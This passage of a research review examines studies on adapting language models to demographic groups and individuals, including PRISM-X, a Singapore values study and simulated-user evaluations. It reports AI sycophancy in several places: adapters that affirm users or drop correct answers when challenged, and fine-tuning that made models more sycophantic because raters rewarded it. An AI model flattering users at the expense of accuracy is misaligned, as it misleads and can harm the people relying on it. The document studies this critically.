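Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy. Zhao and colleagues measured it in seven ways, none of which used survey questions. For three of them, the models replied to 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had decided that each of these posters did. An AI judge scored how warmly each reply affirmed the poster, how far it accepted the poster's account and how much it avoided a plain verdict. The other four measures used factual questions on which the user suggested an answer or challenged the model's first answer.

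The trained adapters received no description of the user, so any change came from the training. On three of the seven measures, the changes differed between groups by more than they would if the group labels were shuffled. One measured how warmly the model affirmed the author, and the other two measured how it reacted to a challenge.

The Democratic adapters affirmed authors more than the Republican ones in all four base models, by 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. They also changed a right answer to a wrong one less often when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", doing so on 10% of questions, compared with 13% for the Republican adapters.

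Adapters with better fit did not reliably behave better when challenged. Of the three income groups, the low-income adapters improved most in fit but also gave up correct answers most often (13%, against 12% for the other two). A difference this small could be due to chance, but fit scores would not have shown even a large difference.

A model can affirm users more without flattering them more. One man wrote that he had left work for five hours while his 92-year-old grandmother was in the hospital, and that his supervisor later accused him of taking advantage. A Democratic adapter supported him, while a Republican one defended workplace policy. The most similar training question asked whether people had reduced their hours to balance work and family, and the two groups' most common answers were opposite. The adapters may have been applying their groups' values to the dispute rather than flattering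 him.

Averaging all seven measures would hide much of this, because increases on some cancel decreases on others. SFT changed the models' manner far more than DPO did, even though it usually improved fit less. All 52 models adapted with SFT became blunter, by more than a point on the five-point scale.

### Ninety-eight groups in Singapore

Zhao and colleagues used broad groups with more than 30 answers to every question. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, divided people much more finely. They took the answers of 2,012 Singaporeans to 214 World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, trust and politics. They formed 98 groups, each defined by one or two of four traits: sex, age, ethnicity and religion.

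Researchers fine-tuned seven open-weight models on the most common answers of 50 groups, naming the group in each prompt. On the other 48 groups, which were combinations the models had not seen in training, such as Malay Muslims, average accuracy rose from 45.0% to 62.4%. GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 57.4%. The benefit mostly disappeared when the models wrote ordinary replies instead of choosing a number. When an AI judge compared those replies with GPT-4.1's, fine-tuning raised the models' overall win rate by only 1.1 percentage points.

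The 17.4-point gain is weak evidence of targeting. The 48 new groups answered the same 214 questions as the training groups and contained the same people, sorted differently. For example, 227 of the 236 Malay respondents were also in the Malay Muslim group. A model that had only learned Singapore's usual answer to each question would also have improved a lot on the new groups. Tan and colleagues did not compare a group's own prompt with another group's, so we can't tell from their data whether the gain came from targeting or from learning the usual answers.

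They also rank the groups by how much each gained. The table shows some of the 27 combinations of age and religion.

| Group | Respondents | Before | After | Gain (points) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist, 25–34 | 77 | 44.1% | 64.5% | 20.4 | 1 |
| Other religion, 55–64 | 32 | 40.6% | 59.9% | 19.3 | 2 |
| Other religion, 35–44 | 31 | 45.2% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 3 |
| Protestant, 16–24 | 33 | 50.9% | 65.0% | 14.1 | 23 |
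| Muslim, 55–64 | 51 | 42.0% | 55.8% | 13.8 | 24 |
| No religion, 16–24 | 43 | 49.9% | 62.4% | 12.6 | 27 |

The three smallest groups rank second, third and twenty-third. With so few people, even the answer counted as correct is uncertain. Suppose 45% of everyone in such a group would choose A and 35% would choose B. B would still come out ahead in about a quarter of samples of 31 people, compared with about one in 200 samples of 517, the number of Chinese Buddhists in the study.

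Tan and colleagues argue that small samples did not distort the answers, because the most common answer's lead over the second was no smaller in small groups than in large ones (a correlation of −0.007). But a lead of the same size is much less reliable in a small group, since 10 points is about three people in a group of 31 and 52 people in a group of 517.

Their confidence intervals don't show how far the ranking of groups depends on who happened to take the survey. To measure that, they would have to resample the respondents. Instead, they calculated intervals for each model's average gain by resampling combinations of question and group, treating each group's most common answer as known. Many groups are also nearly tied, with those ranked 6th to 15th all within one point of each other.

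Comparisons between large groups are more reliable. After training, the models matched the most common answers of the 1,547 Chinese respondents 66.6% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the 236 Malay respondents. That gap of 5.7 points was up from 3 points before training.

Tan and colleagues also report that fine-tuning narrowed the disparity in accuracy between groups but widened the disparity in error size. Both findings depend on their dividing the gap between the best and worst groups by the larger of the two scores. The next table shows the disparity recalculated for the 13 combinations of age and ethnicity, using scores averaged over the seven models. An error of 1 would mean answering at the wrong end of the scale every time.

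| Measure | Gap before | Gap after | Relative gap before | Relative gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10.8 points | 12.5 points | 22% | 18% |
| Average error | 0.081 | 0.070 | 26% | 33% |

Both conclusions reverse when the gaps are measured in absolute terms. As all the groups improve, a gap of a given size becomes smaller relative to accuracy, which rises, and larger relative to error, which falls. Claims that adaptation widened or narrowed inequality therefore need to include the raw scores.

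### What a group's answers reveal about one person

Even a reliable group average may describe an individual poorly. Inferring what a person is like from the average of their group is called the ecological fallacy. Suppose 60% of older users prefer formal replies, 40% prefer casual ones, and the generic model is casual. Giving older users a formal model raises the share who get the style they like from 40% to 60%, but the 40% who prefer casual replies are worse off.

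Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, measured how much demographics help predict individuals' judgments. They combined five datasets in which 2,614 Americans rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They then trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number unique to the rater, or both.

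Demographics improved the predictions when the test used new texts but familiar raters. Raters' ID numbers improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID numbers made no real difference. Demographics barely helped when the test used new raters.

If the model had learned how a group such as older women judges politeness, it should have predicted the ratings of new older women better. To find out what it had learned instead, the researchers compared raters whose combination of characteristics was unique in the data with raters whose combination was common. Demographics helped mainly with the unique raters. A description such as "Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with a high school education" fit only one person in the intimacy data, so it worked like an ID number. Demographics gave no consistent gain for common descriptions, such as white women in their sixties with a college degree.

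A test of a group-adaptive model can have the same flaw if it scores the model on people whose answers were in the training data. The model may do well because it has learned those particular people's views, and still be no use to a new member of the group. The evaluator therefore has to keep some people, as well as some questions, out of the training data.

These results may not apply to every characteristic. Not all of the datasets included political leaning, the characteristic with the largest effects in Zhao and colleagues' study. Orlikowski and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein in which demographics improved predictions of individual ratings but ID numbers made them worse.

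### Individual accuracy and stereotyping

In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how including a demographic profile in a model's prompt affects individuals. They had seven models answer 55 questions for each of 1,000 people from the World Values Survey. The profile gave the person's age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status.

Accuracy here is the correlation between a person's answers and the model's. The profile raised the average correlation for five of the seven models, by 0.03 to 0.27, and lowered it for the other two. GPT-5.1's average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613.

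They also calculated a homogenization rate, the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to their group's median answers than their own answers were. If a random member of the same group answered in place of the model, the rate would be about 50%. When the models were given profiles, it was 80.8% for GPT-5.1 and 83.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, which also had the highest correlation.

A model could score above 50% by giving every group middling answers. Zhong and colleagues therefore used a permutation test to check whether the rate for the real groups exceeded 95% of the rates from 10,000 shuffles of the group labels. Five models passed for all six characteristics, so their answers did follow the groups. Qwen2.5-7B passed for only three despite a rate of 69.4%, which suggests that middling answers can account for much of a high rate.

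Zhong and colleagues call this pattern stereotyping, which is a fair description, and argue that the models gain accuracy by sacrificing individuality. But a statistician who knew only someone's group would also predict the group's typical answers to keep the expected error small, and would have a homogenization rate of about 100%. Much of the problem therefore comes from the profile, which contains too little about the person for any model to do much better.

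Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments lowered the average homogenization rate from 66.2% to 43.8%, but it did not make the models more accurate about individuals. GPT-5.1's correlation fell to 0.539 with the career conversations and 0.574 with the investment conversations, both below its score with no information about the person. In 80 real conversations from the PRISM dataset, three of the four models' answers also moved away from the group center. Without those people's own survey answers, it is unclear whether the models' answers moved closer to the individuals.

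### Group differences among 1,095 raters

Groups may still judge chatbots differently. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person rated five chatbot responses to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. The researchers estimated the effects of country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity together, so that a difference between, say, conservatives and liberals would not just reflect a difference in age.

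Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did. On emotional awareness, Black participants rated them 44% higher than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% higher than liberals did. Of the 20 pairings of a rating with gender, age, politics or ethnicity, seven showed a significant difference, four of them with p-values below 0.001. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, so at least some of these differences are very likely real.

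The percentages are probably differences in odds, as is usual for this kind of regression. If so, the groups overlap heavily. If half of white participants would give a response at least a certain score for emotional awareness, odds 44% higher mean that 59% of Black participants would. Agreement within groups was also modest, between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Groups can therefore really differ even if, as Orlikowski and colleagues found, demographics are a poor guide to an individual rater.

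Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated this with seven base models. Training on women's ratings improved the toxicity score by 3.4 percentage points more than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 5.0 points better after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 4.7 points better after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

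A developer's choice of raters therefore changes how the model behaves, and how the developer processes their ratings may matter at least as much. Keeping every rater's score reduced toxicity by about 53% more than replacing disagreements with the majority's view.

A lower toxicity score for the model trained on women's ratings doesn't show that women would be happier with it, or that men would be happier with the other one. To find that out, researchers would have to let women and men use both models.

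## Evidence from experiments with people

PRISM-X, the follow-up study with 530 raters, had people talk to the models before judging them. It personalized a model to individuals rather than demographic groups, but it also included a pooled model with equal training, so it directly measured the gain from targeting. Other experiments have followed people for several days and recorded more than which response they preferred.

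### The PRISM dataset

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) describes 8,011 live conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Each person first answered a survey about their background and values, and wrote a few sentences about how an AI model should behave. They then typed a message, saw responses from up to four of 21 models, and rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants couldn't see, and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model.

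Unlike most early preference datasets, PRISM records who made each choice, so a developer can train a model on one person's choices and later ask the same person to judge it. Its American and British samples match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, but the dataset as a whole overrepresents White, Western and English-speaking people.

### How P-DPO works

Kirk and colleagues trained the personalized model with P-DPO, a version of DPO that uses the individual user codes of Li and colleagues. Suppose a person u preferred response y₁ to response y₂ after the prompt x. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for the same model before training. Ordinary DPO calculates a margin:

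m = β × [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))]

The margin m starts at zero and grows as training makes the preferred response more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than each was at the start. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. Training lowers −log σ(m), which is 0.69 when m is 0 and 0.13 when m is 2.

P-DPO calculates two margins for every choice. For m(u), the person's own code goes in front of the prompt, and for m(u₀), a generic code does. Training then lowers

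−α log σ(m(u)) − (1 − α) log σ(m(u₀))

Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, so fitting the individual and fitting people in general counted equally. Each person's code is a weighted mixture of ten shared components, and only these ten weights distinguish one person from another. The model can therefore learn a code from a few dozen ratings, but it may be unable to fit someone with unusual tastes.

The pooled model learned from the same choices with ordinary DPO. It started from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and used the same training settings.

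### What the 530 participants preferred

Participants' preferences could have changed in the two years since they supplied the training data, but 92% agreed that what they had written about good AI behavior in 2023 still represented their views.

Each participant completed four trials: one on any topic, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on their emotional wellbeing. In every trial they sent an opening message to four models and picked the best response. They then talked to all four for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The fourth model was a generic one with a description of the participant in its prompt. The comparison was blind, and the models appeared in random positions on the screen.

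The table compares each adapted model with the generic one. An odds ratio of 1.46 means participants chose the model about 1.46 times as often as the generic one. The last column gives the uncorrected p-value for the difference between the personalized and pooled models.

| Measure | Pooled | Personalized | Prompted | Personalized vs. pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice after one response (odds ratio) | 1.31 | 1.46 | 0.80 | p = 0.045 |
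| Ranked first after talking (odds ratio) | 1.60 | 1.70 | 0.80 | p = 0.31 |
| Rating (points) | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 | p = 0.031 |
| Weekly price | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 | p = 0.043 |

Both fine-tuned models, personalized and pooled, clearly beat the generic one. The targeting gain on ratings was only 1.46 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.8. Participants ranked the personalized model above the generic one 59% of the time but above the pooled one only 51% of the time (interval 49% to 53%).

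Kirk and colleagues corrected for multiple testing with the false discovery rate. Of the four differences in the last column, only the one in preference ratings remained significant (p = 0.035). Their correction was lenient because they grouped these tests with comparisons against the prompted model that all had tiny p-values, which makes the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds easier to meet. Participants also rated how engaging and how personalized each model was. If Holm's method were applied only to the personalized–pooled differences on the three rating scales, the difference in engagement would be significant but the difference in preference would not.

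### The effect of failed responses

Technical errors complicate the comparison. In about 6.7% of conversations, a response failed to generate, usually because no processor was available. When the first response failed, participants rated the model about 56 points lower. The pooled model failed more often than the others, which lowered its ratings for reasons unrelated to its training.

Kirk and colleagues tried six ways of handling the errors. The table gives each model's rating relative to the generic model.

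| Handling of errors | Pooled | Personalized | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | +2.26 | +6.30 | 4.04 |
| Adjust for any error | +3.30 | +6.21 | 2.91 |
| Adjust separately for first-response and later errors | +4.33 | +5.78 | 1.45 |
| Drop the affected conversations | +5.33 | +6.23 | 0.90 |
| Drop every trial with an error | +5.55 | +6.23 | 0.68 |
| Drop every participant who had an error | +5.79 | +6.20 | 0.41 |

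The main analysis used the third method, which fit the data best among those that kept all participants. Kirk and colleagues describe their main findings as robust to the choice of method. The comparisons with the generic model are robust, but the targeting gain ranges from 0.41 to 4.04 points. In trials without any errors, the gain is 0.68 points with a standard error of about 0.7, so the true gain could easily be zero.

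The targeting gain in first choices is more robust. In trials without errors, the odds ratios were 1.44 for the personalized model and 1.29 for the pooled one, almost the same as in the main analysis. Personalizing to individuals therefore probably had a small real effect on which first response people liked, but it is much less certain that the effect lasted through a conversation.

### The prompted model

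The prompted model performed poorly, but Kirk and colleagues caution against concluding that giving a model information about its user does harm, because they used small open models and did not optimize the prompts. They expect prompting to work better with frontier models. Since most commercial chatbots personalize through the prompt, this part of the experiment provides little evidence about those products.

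The comparison also changed the model size along with the prompt. The generic model was an 8B model. Half the participants got a prompted version of the 8B model, and half got a prompted version of the much larger 70B model, which scored 6.0 points lower than the prompted 8B model. Only the first half could therefore compare models of the same size. Given the 6.0-point gap, the average penalty implies that the prompted 8B model scored about 1 point below the generic model and the prompted 70B model about 7 points below it. Personal information in the prompt may have made little difference.

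Kirk and colleagues also randomized what the prompt contained. Some participants' prompts had only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, which was the closest the experiment came to adapting a model to a group. Other prompts also included the participant's own statement of what they wanted and a summary of their past choices. The demographic-only prompts scored 0.9 points lower, but the interval ran from 3.7 points lower to 1.9 points higher, so the richer prompts had no clear advantage.

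### Longer and more flattering responses

Fine-tuning made the responses longer. The two fine-tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one, although all four were instructed to write about 50 words. Each additional 100 characters raised the odds that participants would choose a response by 57%. Adjusting for length reduced the odds ratio for first choices from 1.46 to 1.14 for the personalized model and from 1.31 to 1.02 for the pooled model, so length may account for the pooled model's entire advantage in first choices.

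Kirk and colleagues interpret the remaining advantage as a sign that individual personalization does more than lengthen responses. They compare the personalized model with the generic one, but the pooled model is the better comparison. On first choices, the personalized model's odds were about 1.1 times the pooled model's both before and after the adjustment, which supports their interpretation. On ratings, the gap shrank from 1.46 points to 0.72. That adjustment may overcorrect, because it uses the length of the whole conversation, and participants wrote slightly more to the personalized model. If they wrote more because they liked it, adjusting for length removes part of a real benefit.

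Fine-tuning also changed the models' manner. An AI judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Kirk and colleagues then estimated how each trait related to participants' ratings, holding the other traits and length constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
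| Sycophancy | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

If these associations were causal, sycophancy and friendliness together would add about 1.8 points to a fine-tuned model's rating, more than the entire gain from targeting. They may not be causal, since people who enjoy a conversation may also prompt the model to reply more warmly. Specific content seems to have mattered most. This is more encouraging, because specific answers are usually more useful.

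### Could 530 people reveal differences between groups?

Kirk and colleagues report no results by demographic group. They tested whether the models' effects varied with the topic of conversation and found no significant variation in preferences. They mention neither a preregistration nor a plan to compare groups. The ratings are linked to the participants' PRISM profiles, so someone could compare groups, but the analysis would be exploratory and have very little statistical power.

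The targeting gain has a standard error of 0.676 points, which limits how small an effect the experiment can detect. For each group, the table gives the smallest gain that a single test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, and the smallest difference between that group and everyone else that such a test would detect equally often. Both are calculated assuming that ratings are equally noisy in every group.

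| Group | Participants | Detectable targeting gain | Detectable difference from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 530 | 1.9 | |
| Women | 265 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Christians | 190 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Aged 55 or over | 140 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Black participants | 50 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Muslims | 8 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

The overall gain of 1.46 points is smaller than the 1.9 points the study could reliably detect. The study would be likely to detect a difference between women's targeting gain and everyone else's only if it were at least 3.8 points, over twice the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain would take about 3,600 people if the two groups were the same size, and about 9,900 if one group made up a tenth of the sample.

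These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the statistical model accounts for some people rating everything higher than others do, but not for some people gaining more from personalization than others. If the gain from targeting varied between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error would rise from 0.676 to about 0.80, and the p-value for the overall gain would rise from 0.031 to about 0.07. However, the model also omits any tendency to rate all four conversations in a trial alike, and including that would reduce the standard error.

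Participants wrote their own opening messages, so the results cover a wide range of prompts. This avoids a problem with many comparisons of language models, which rely on a small set of prompts chosen by the researchers.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment by Google DeepMind, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. The control version had no information about the person. The memory version's prompt included a summary of their earlier conversations. The survey version's prompt included a summary of a long questionnaire they had completed about their life, habits and personality.

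The team preregistered the trial and aimed for 380 people per version, enough for at least 90% power to detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations after correction for multiple tests. The analysis included about 330 people per version, so the trial still had good power to detect differences of that size, but not one as small as the targeting gain in PRISM-X.

Participants noticed the personalization, rating the memory version 0.67 standard deviations more personalized than the control and the survey version 0.79. But compared with the control, neither version made them feel closer to the chatbot or think it more competent. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points over the five days in all three versions, and the largest difference between versions was 0.06 points. Ratings of competence and usefulness also rose, but personalization did not significantly speed up either increase.

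Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure drove these changes more than personalization did. Their conclusion about personalization is better supported because they assigned personalization at random. Exposure is a plausible explanation for the rise, but the trial did not isolate its effect. Nobody was randomly assigned to more or less exposure, and no group answered the daily questions without using a chatbot. The topic also changed every day, and the analysis left out people who quit before the fifth session, some of whom may have been losing interest in the chatbot.

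Only one preregistered outcome showed a significant difference between a personalized version and the control. After the five days, people who had used the control or memory version had become less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those who had used the survey version did not become less comfortable asking experts (p = 0.030 after correction). For this outcome, the team had replaced its planned separate analyses with a combined one. The change was sensible because the combined analysis tests the differences directly, but a single result from a changed analysis needs replication.

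In exploratory results, people were less inclined after the first session to take advice from the personalized versions than from the control, by 0.35 standard deviations for the memory version and 0.41 for the survey version. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know too much may put people off. But on the first day the memory version had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it differed from the control only in its instructions to personalize. The team acknowledges that the wording of those instructions may explain the result.

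Akbulut and colleagues also summarize a longitudinal randomized trial that Kirk and colleagues published in 2025. It mainly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to build a relationship with the user, but it also varied whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. This access did not make the chatbot more appealing or affect people's social and emotional health, but it made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend instead of a tool and to perceive AI as conscious.

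A smaller experiment had more favorable results. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant that offers help, such as reminders, without being asked. They trained it on the preferences of 1,000 simulated people, then adapted it to each user through simple feedback. The 34 participants preferred the personalized assistant's responses more often than not, and reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions.

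In the DeepMind trial's control group, people's opinions of the chatbot improved over several days without any adaptation, which is a reason for caution here. The training on simulated people could also have improved the assistant for everyone, so a win over an untuned model would not show how much adapting to the individual helped. And 34 people are far too few to compare groups.

None of this evidence shows that one demographic group gains more from personalization than another. The DeepMind trial's five research questions all concern average effects. With about 330 people per version, comparing one personalized version with the control could reliably detect a difference in effect between two equally sized groups only if that difference was at least about 0.44 standard deviations. If one group made up a tenth of the sample, the difference would have to be at least about 0.73 standard deviations.

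### Preference or long-term benefit

All the main results in PRISM-X concern what people liked within about an hour. For many uses, that is a reasonable outcome to measure. Users are the best judges of whether an email sounds like them or an explanation is clear enough. Asking them also avoids having researchers decide what is good for other people. Because each person can try several models, preferences are relatively easy to measure precisely.

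Even one person's preferences are noisy. In PRISM-X, a participant's ratings and rankings from the same trial agreed on the favorite model only 69% of the time. Participants' behavior matched their stated preferences even less. The model a participant wrote to first or most often was the one they rated or ranked highest in only about 30% to 39% of cases.

Willingness to pay has similar weaknesses as a test. The bids in PRISM-X were hypothetical, since nobody received a subscription. People may also pay more for something because the pitch suits them. Akbulut and colleagues describe a study by Matz and others in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more, including in how much they would pay or donate. But Hackenburg and others found only a small effect of personalization in a study of political persuasion.

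The more serious problem is that people can like a response that is bad for them. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in conflicts with others. PRISM-X participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic models, so training on ratings may encourage this kind of harm. The harm could also be unequal, since Zhao and colleagues found that adapting models to different groups changed sycophancy by different amounts. Kirk and colleagues stress that they measured no long-term harm themselves, and warn only that the traits people reward in the short term may not serve them well later.

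Researchers can instead measure what happens afterward, such as whether a student learned the material or whether someone's relationship improved. These outcomes are closer to what most people mean by being better off, but they also involve judgments. For example, Akbulut and colleagues are concerned that people became less comfortable asking friends for advice, but someone whose friends give bad advice might consider that an improvement. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking people at the start what they want from the model and checking later whether they got it.

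Studies of long-term outcomes also need far more people, because researchers have to give different models to different people, and differences between people add noise. Detecting PRISM-X's targeting gain of 1.46 points this way would take about 4,600 people per model, with one rating per person. An effect on learning or loneliness might be larger, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

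People may also care how a model was personalized, regardless of how good its answers are. PRISM-X participants rated personalization methods for usefulness, comfort and how much control they kept. On a 100-point scale, methods that use a person's stated preferences averaged about 76, those that use demographics about 61, and those that use psychological characteristics about 50. A group-adaptive model based on demographics could therefore give people slightly better answers while using a method they like less than one based on their stated preferences.

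The right outcome to measure depends on what the model is for. If a developer claims only that older users prefer a certain style, blind ratings from older users are enough. If the model is a tutor, an adviser or a companion, the developer should also show that people do at least as well with it over time as they would with the pooled model.

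## Evidence from simulated users and AI judges

Most personalization methods are never tested in an experiment like PRISM-X. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers usually test these methods, including the one behind PRISM-X's personalized model, on simulated users. A simulated user is a language model told to play a person with a given profile. Many researchers also use an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human rater.

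Developers use simulated users mainly because studies with real people cost more. PRISM-X participants earned £12 an hour for about 52 minutes, so 530 of them cost roughly £5,500. A company can afford that once, but probably not for each of the dozens of versions it trains. *UXBench Pro* cites a review of 548 user experience studies in which the median study had only 20 participants, far too few to compare groups. Simulated users are cheap, and a developer can create thousands of them for any group.

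### A win in every cluster

A typical claim comes from a team at Apple. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, changed a common training method called GRPO. For each prompt, GRPO samples several responses, gives each a reward, and reinforces those with a high advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of rewards

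GRPO calculates a response's advantage by comparing its reward with the average and standard deviation of rewards for the same prompt. The new method, P-GRPO, uses the average and standard deviation of all earlier rewards in the user's cluster, a set of users with similar preferences. Suppose responses for one cluster average a reward of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and every response to a new prompt earns 0.5. GRPO gives each response an advantage of 0, so the model learns nothing from them, while P-GRPO gives each an advantage of 2.

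The team used P-GRPO and GRPO to train models to write book reviews and to describe the next song a listener would play. An AI judge compared the resulting texts, and P-GRPO won more often than GRPO in every cluster.

These wins don't show that any group of people is better off. The book clusters are star ratings, so one reader can belong to several. Both models had the star rating or listening history in their prompts, so the test compares two ways of training a personalized model and includes no generic model. No person rated the texts. The judge's prompt included the real review or song description, and training had rewarded similarity to that same text, so the wins mostly show better imitation of it.

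The margins also varied. On book reviews, P-GRPO won 67% to 75% of comparisons, depending on the judge and the wording of its prompt. On songs, it won 50.1% to 56.0%. Where it won only 50.1% overall, it can hardly have been clearly ahead in all ten clusters.

The same paper has better evidence of targeting, from a test that needed no judge. Models predicted which of four films a real person watched next, with clusters based on age, gender and occupation. P-GRPO was right 75.7% of the time, compared with 71.9% for GRPO (p = 0.009). When Wang and colleagues assigned the cluster labels at random, P-GRPO's accuracy fell to 72.0%, so the gain depended on grouping people correctly. The test did not measure whether the models helped people, though. The size of the gain is also less certain, because the paper also gives 65.8% and 63.8% for what appears to be the same comparison.

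### The simulated half of PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. Its prompt contained the person's demographics, values and stated wishes for AI behavior. In one condition, the simulator read the person's real conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

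The researchers compared rankings of four models using Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the six possible pairs. Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and random rankings average 0. The last column of the table compares each person's ratings with their own rankings from the same trial, and shows how often people favored each screen position.

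| Measure | Simulator reads real conversations | Simulator holds its own | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall scores for the models | 0.99 | 0.98 | |
| Average Kendall's tau with the person's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Identifies the person's favorite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Ranks the model shown first as best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
| Ranks the model shown last as best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

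The correlations are limited evidence of the simulators' accuracy because they rest on only four models, two of which people clearly preferred to the others. Based on people's rankings, the personalized model had a 31% chance of being ranked first, and the pooled model had a 30% chance. The simulators' typical error on this scale was about 1 percentage point, as large as the difference between those two models. The simulator that read the real conversations put the pooled model ahead, reversing the human result. Because the human difference was itself barely detectable, the reversal is weak evidence that personalization failed, but it does show that these simulators could not measure a targeting gain of this size.

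A tau of 0.57 may be too high a standard for the simulator that held its own conversations, since it ranked different conversations from the ones the person had. But giving the simulator the person's real opening message made little difference.

The results look worse against a simpler baseline that ignores the profiles and gives everyone the overall human ranking. Based on the win rates Kirk and colleagues report, this baseline would have an average tau of about 0.18 and identify the right favorite about 31% of the time. The simulator that generated its own conversations did no better, despite having each person's profile. The simulator given the real conversations did somewhat better, but those conversations also showed how the person reacted to each model.

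The simulated users also differed less from one another than real people did, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing. Simulated users chose topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while only the real participants raised abortion, British immigration or recent news. On a 10-point scale of sycophancy toward the chatbot, simulated users averaged 3.4 and real ones 1.2. The chatbots also gave more sycophantic and more opinionated replies to simulated users, so the simulation changed the chatbot behavior it was meant to measure.

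### Why subgroup claims suffer most

A simulator can get the overall ranking right while missing differences between groups. If 60% of older people prefer model A, 60% of younger people prefer model B, and the groups are the same size, a simulator that splits evenly for everyone matches the overall result but shows no difference between the groups. Developers usually cite validation on the overall ranking, which cannot detect this error.

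Simulators can also create false differences between groups, because persona prompts push answers toward each group's typical view, as the survey evidence showed. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found this kind of stereotyping in all four models it tested. The models predicted individuals' survey answers no better than a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. These findings cover only simulators prompted with demographics to answer surveys, but that is the usual way to simulate a group.

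The preference for whichever model comes first is easier to handle. Kirk and colleagues randomized the order, so the bias largely canceled out over 1,855 trials. For a small group, the evaluator should also run each comparison in every order.

Simulators may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in four countries complete online shopping tasks with an AI agent, and compared the agent's success rate with its rate when a language model played the customer. The gap between the two rates, averaged across six levels of task difficulty, was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for the first group and 39.4% for the second.

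Some of this gap is an artifact. The researchers sorted tasks by how often simulated users had succeeded in five runs, and a task that failed all five partly through bad luck would do better with any user on the next try. But this affects both groups alike, so it doesn't explain why the gap was larger for one of them. The researchers also used the same simulated results for every group and never asked the simulator to write in a dialect, which might have helped. A developer who relied on these simulated customers would not have seen that the agent served one group much worse. Changing only the model that played the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 points.

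### Judges that reward visible personalization

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, took facts about 47 real chatbot users from their past conversations and asked three annotators which facts should affect the answer to a new prompt. Five language models then answered each prompt with and without the relevant facts. The annotators judged 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean that most personalized responses were worse. Personalized responses from the best two models scored slightly above neutral on average, but personalization made some open-weight models' responses worse.

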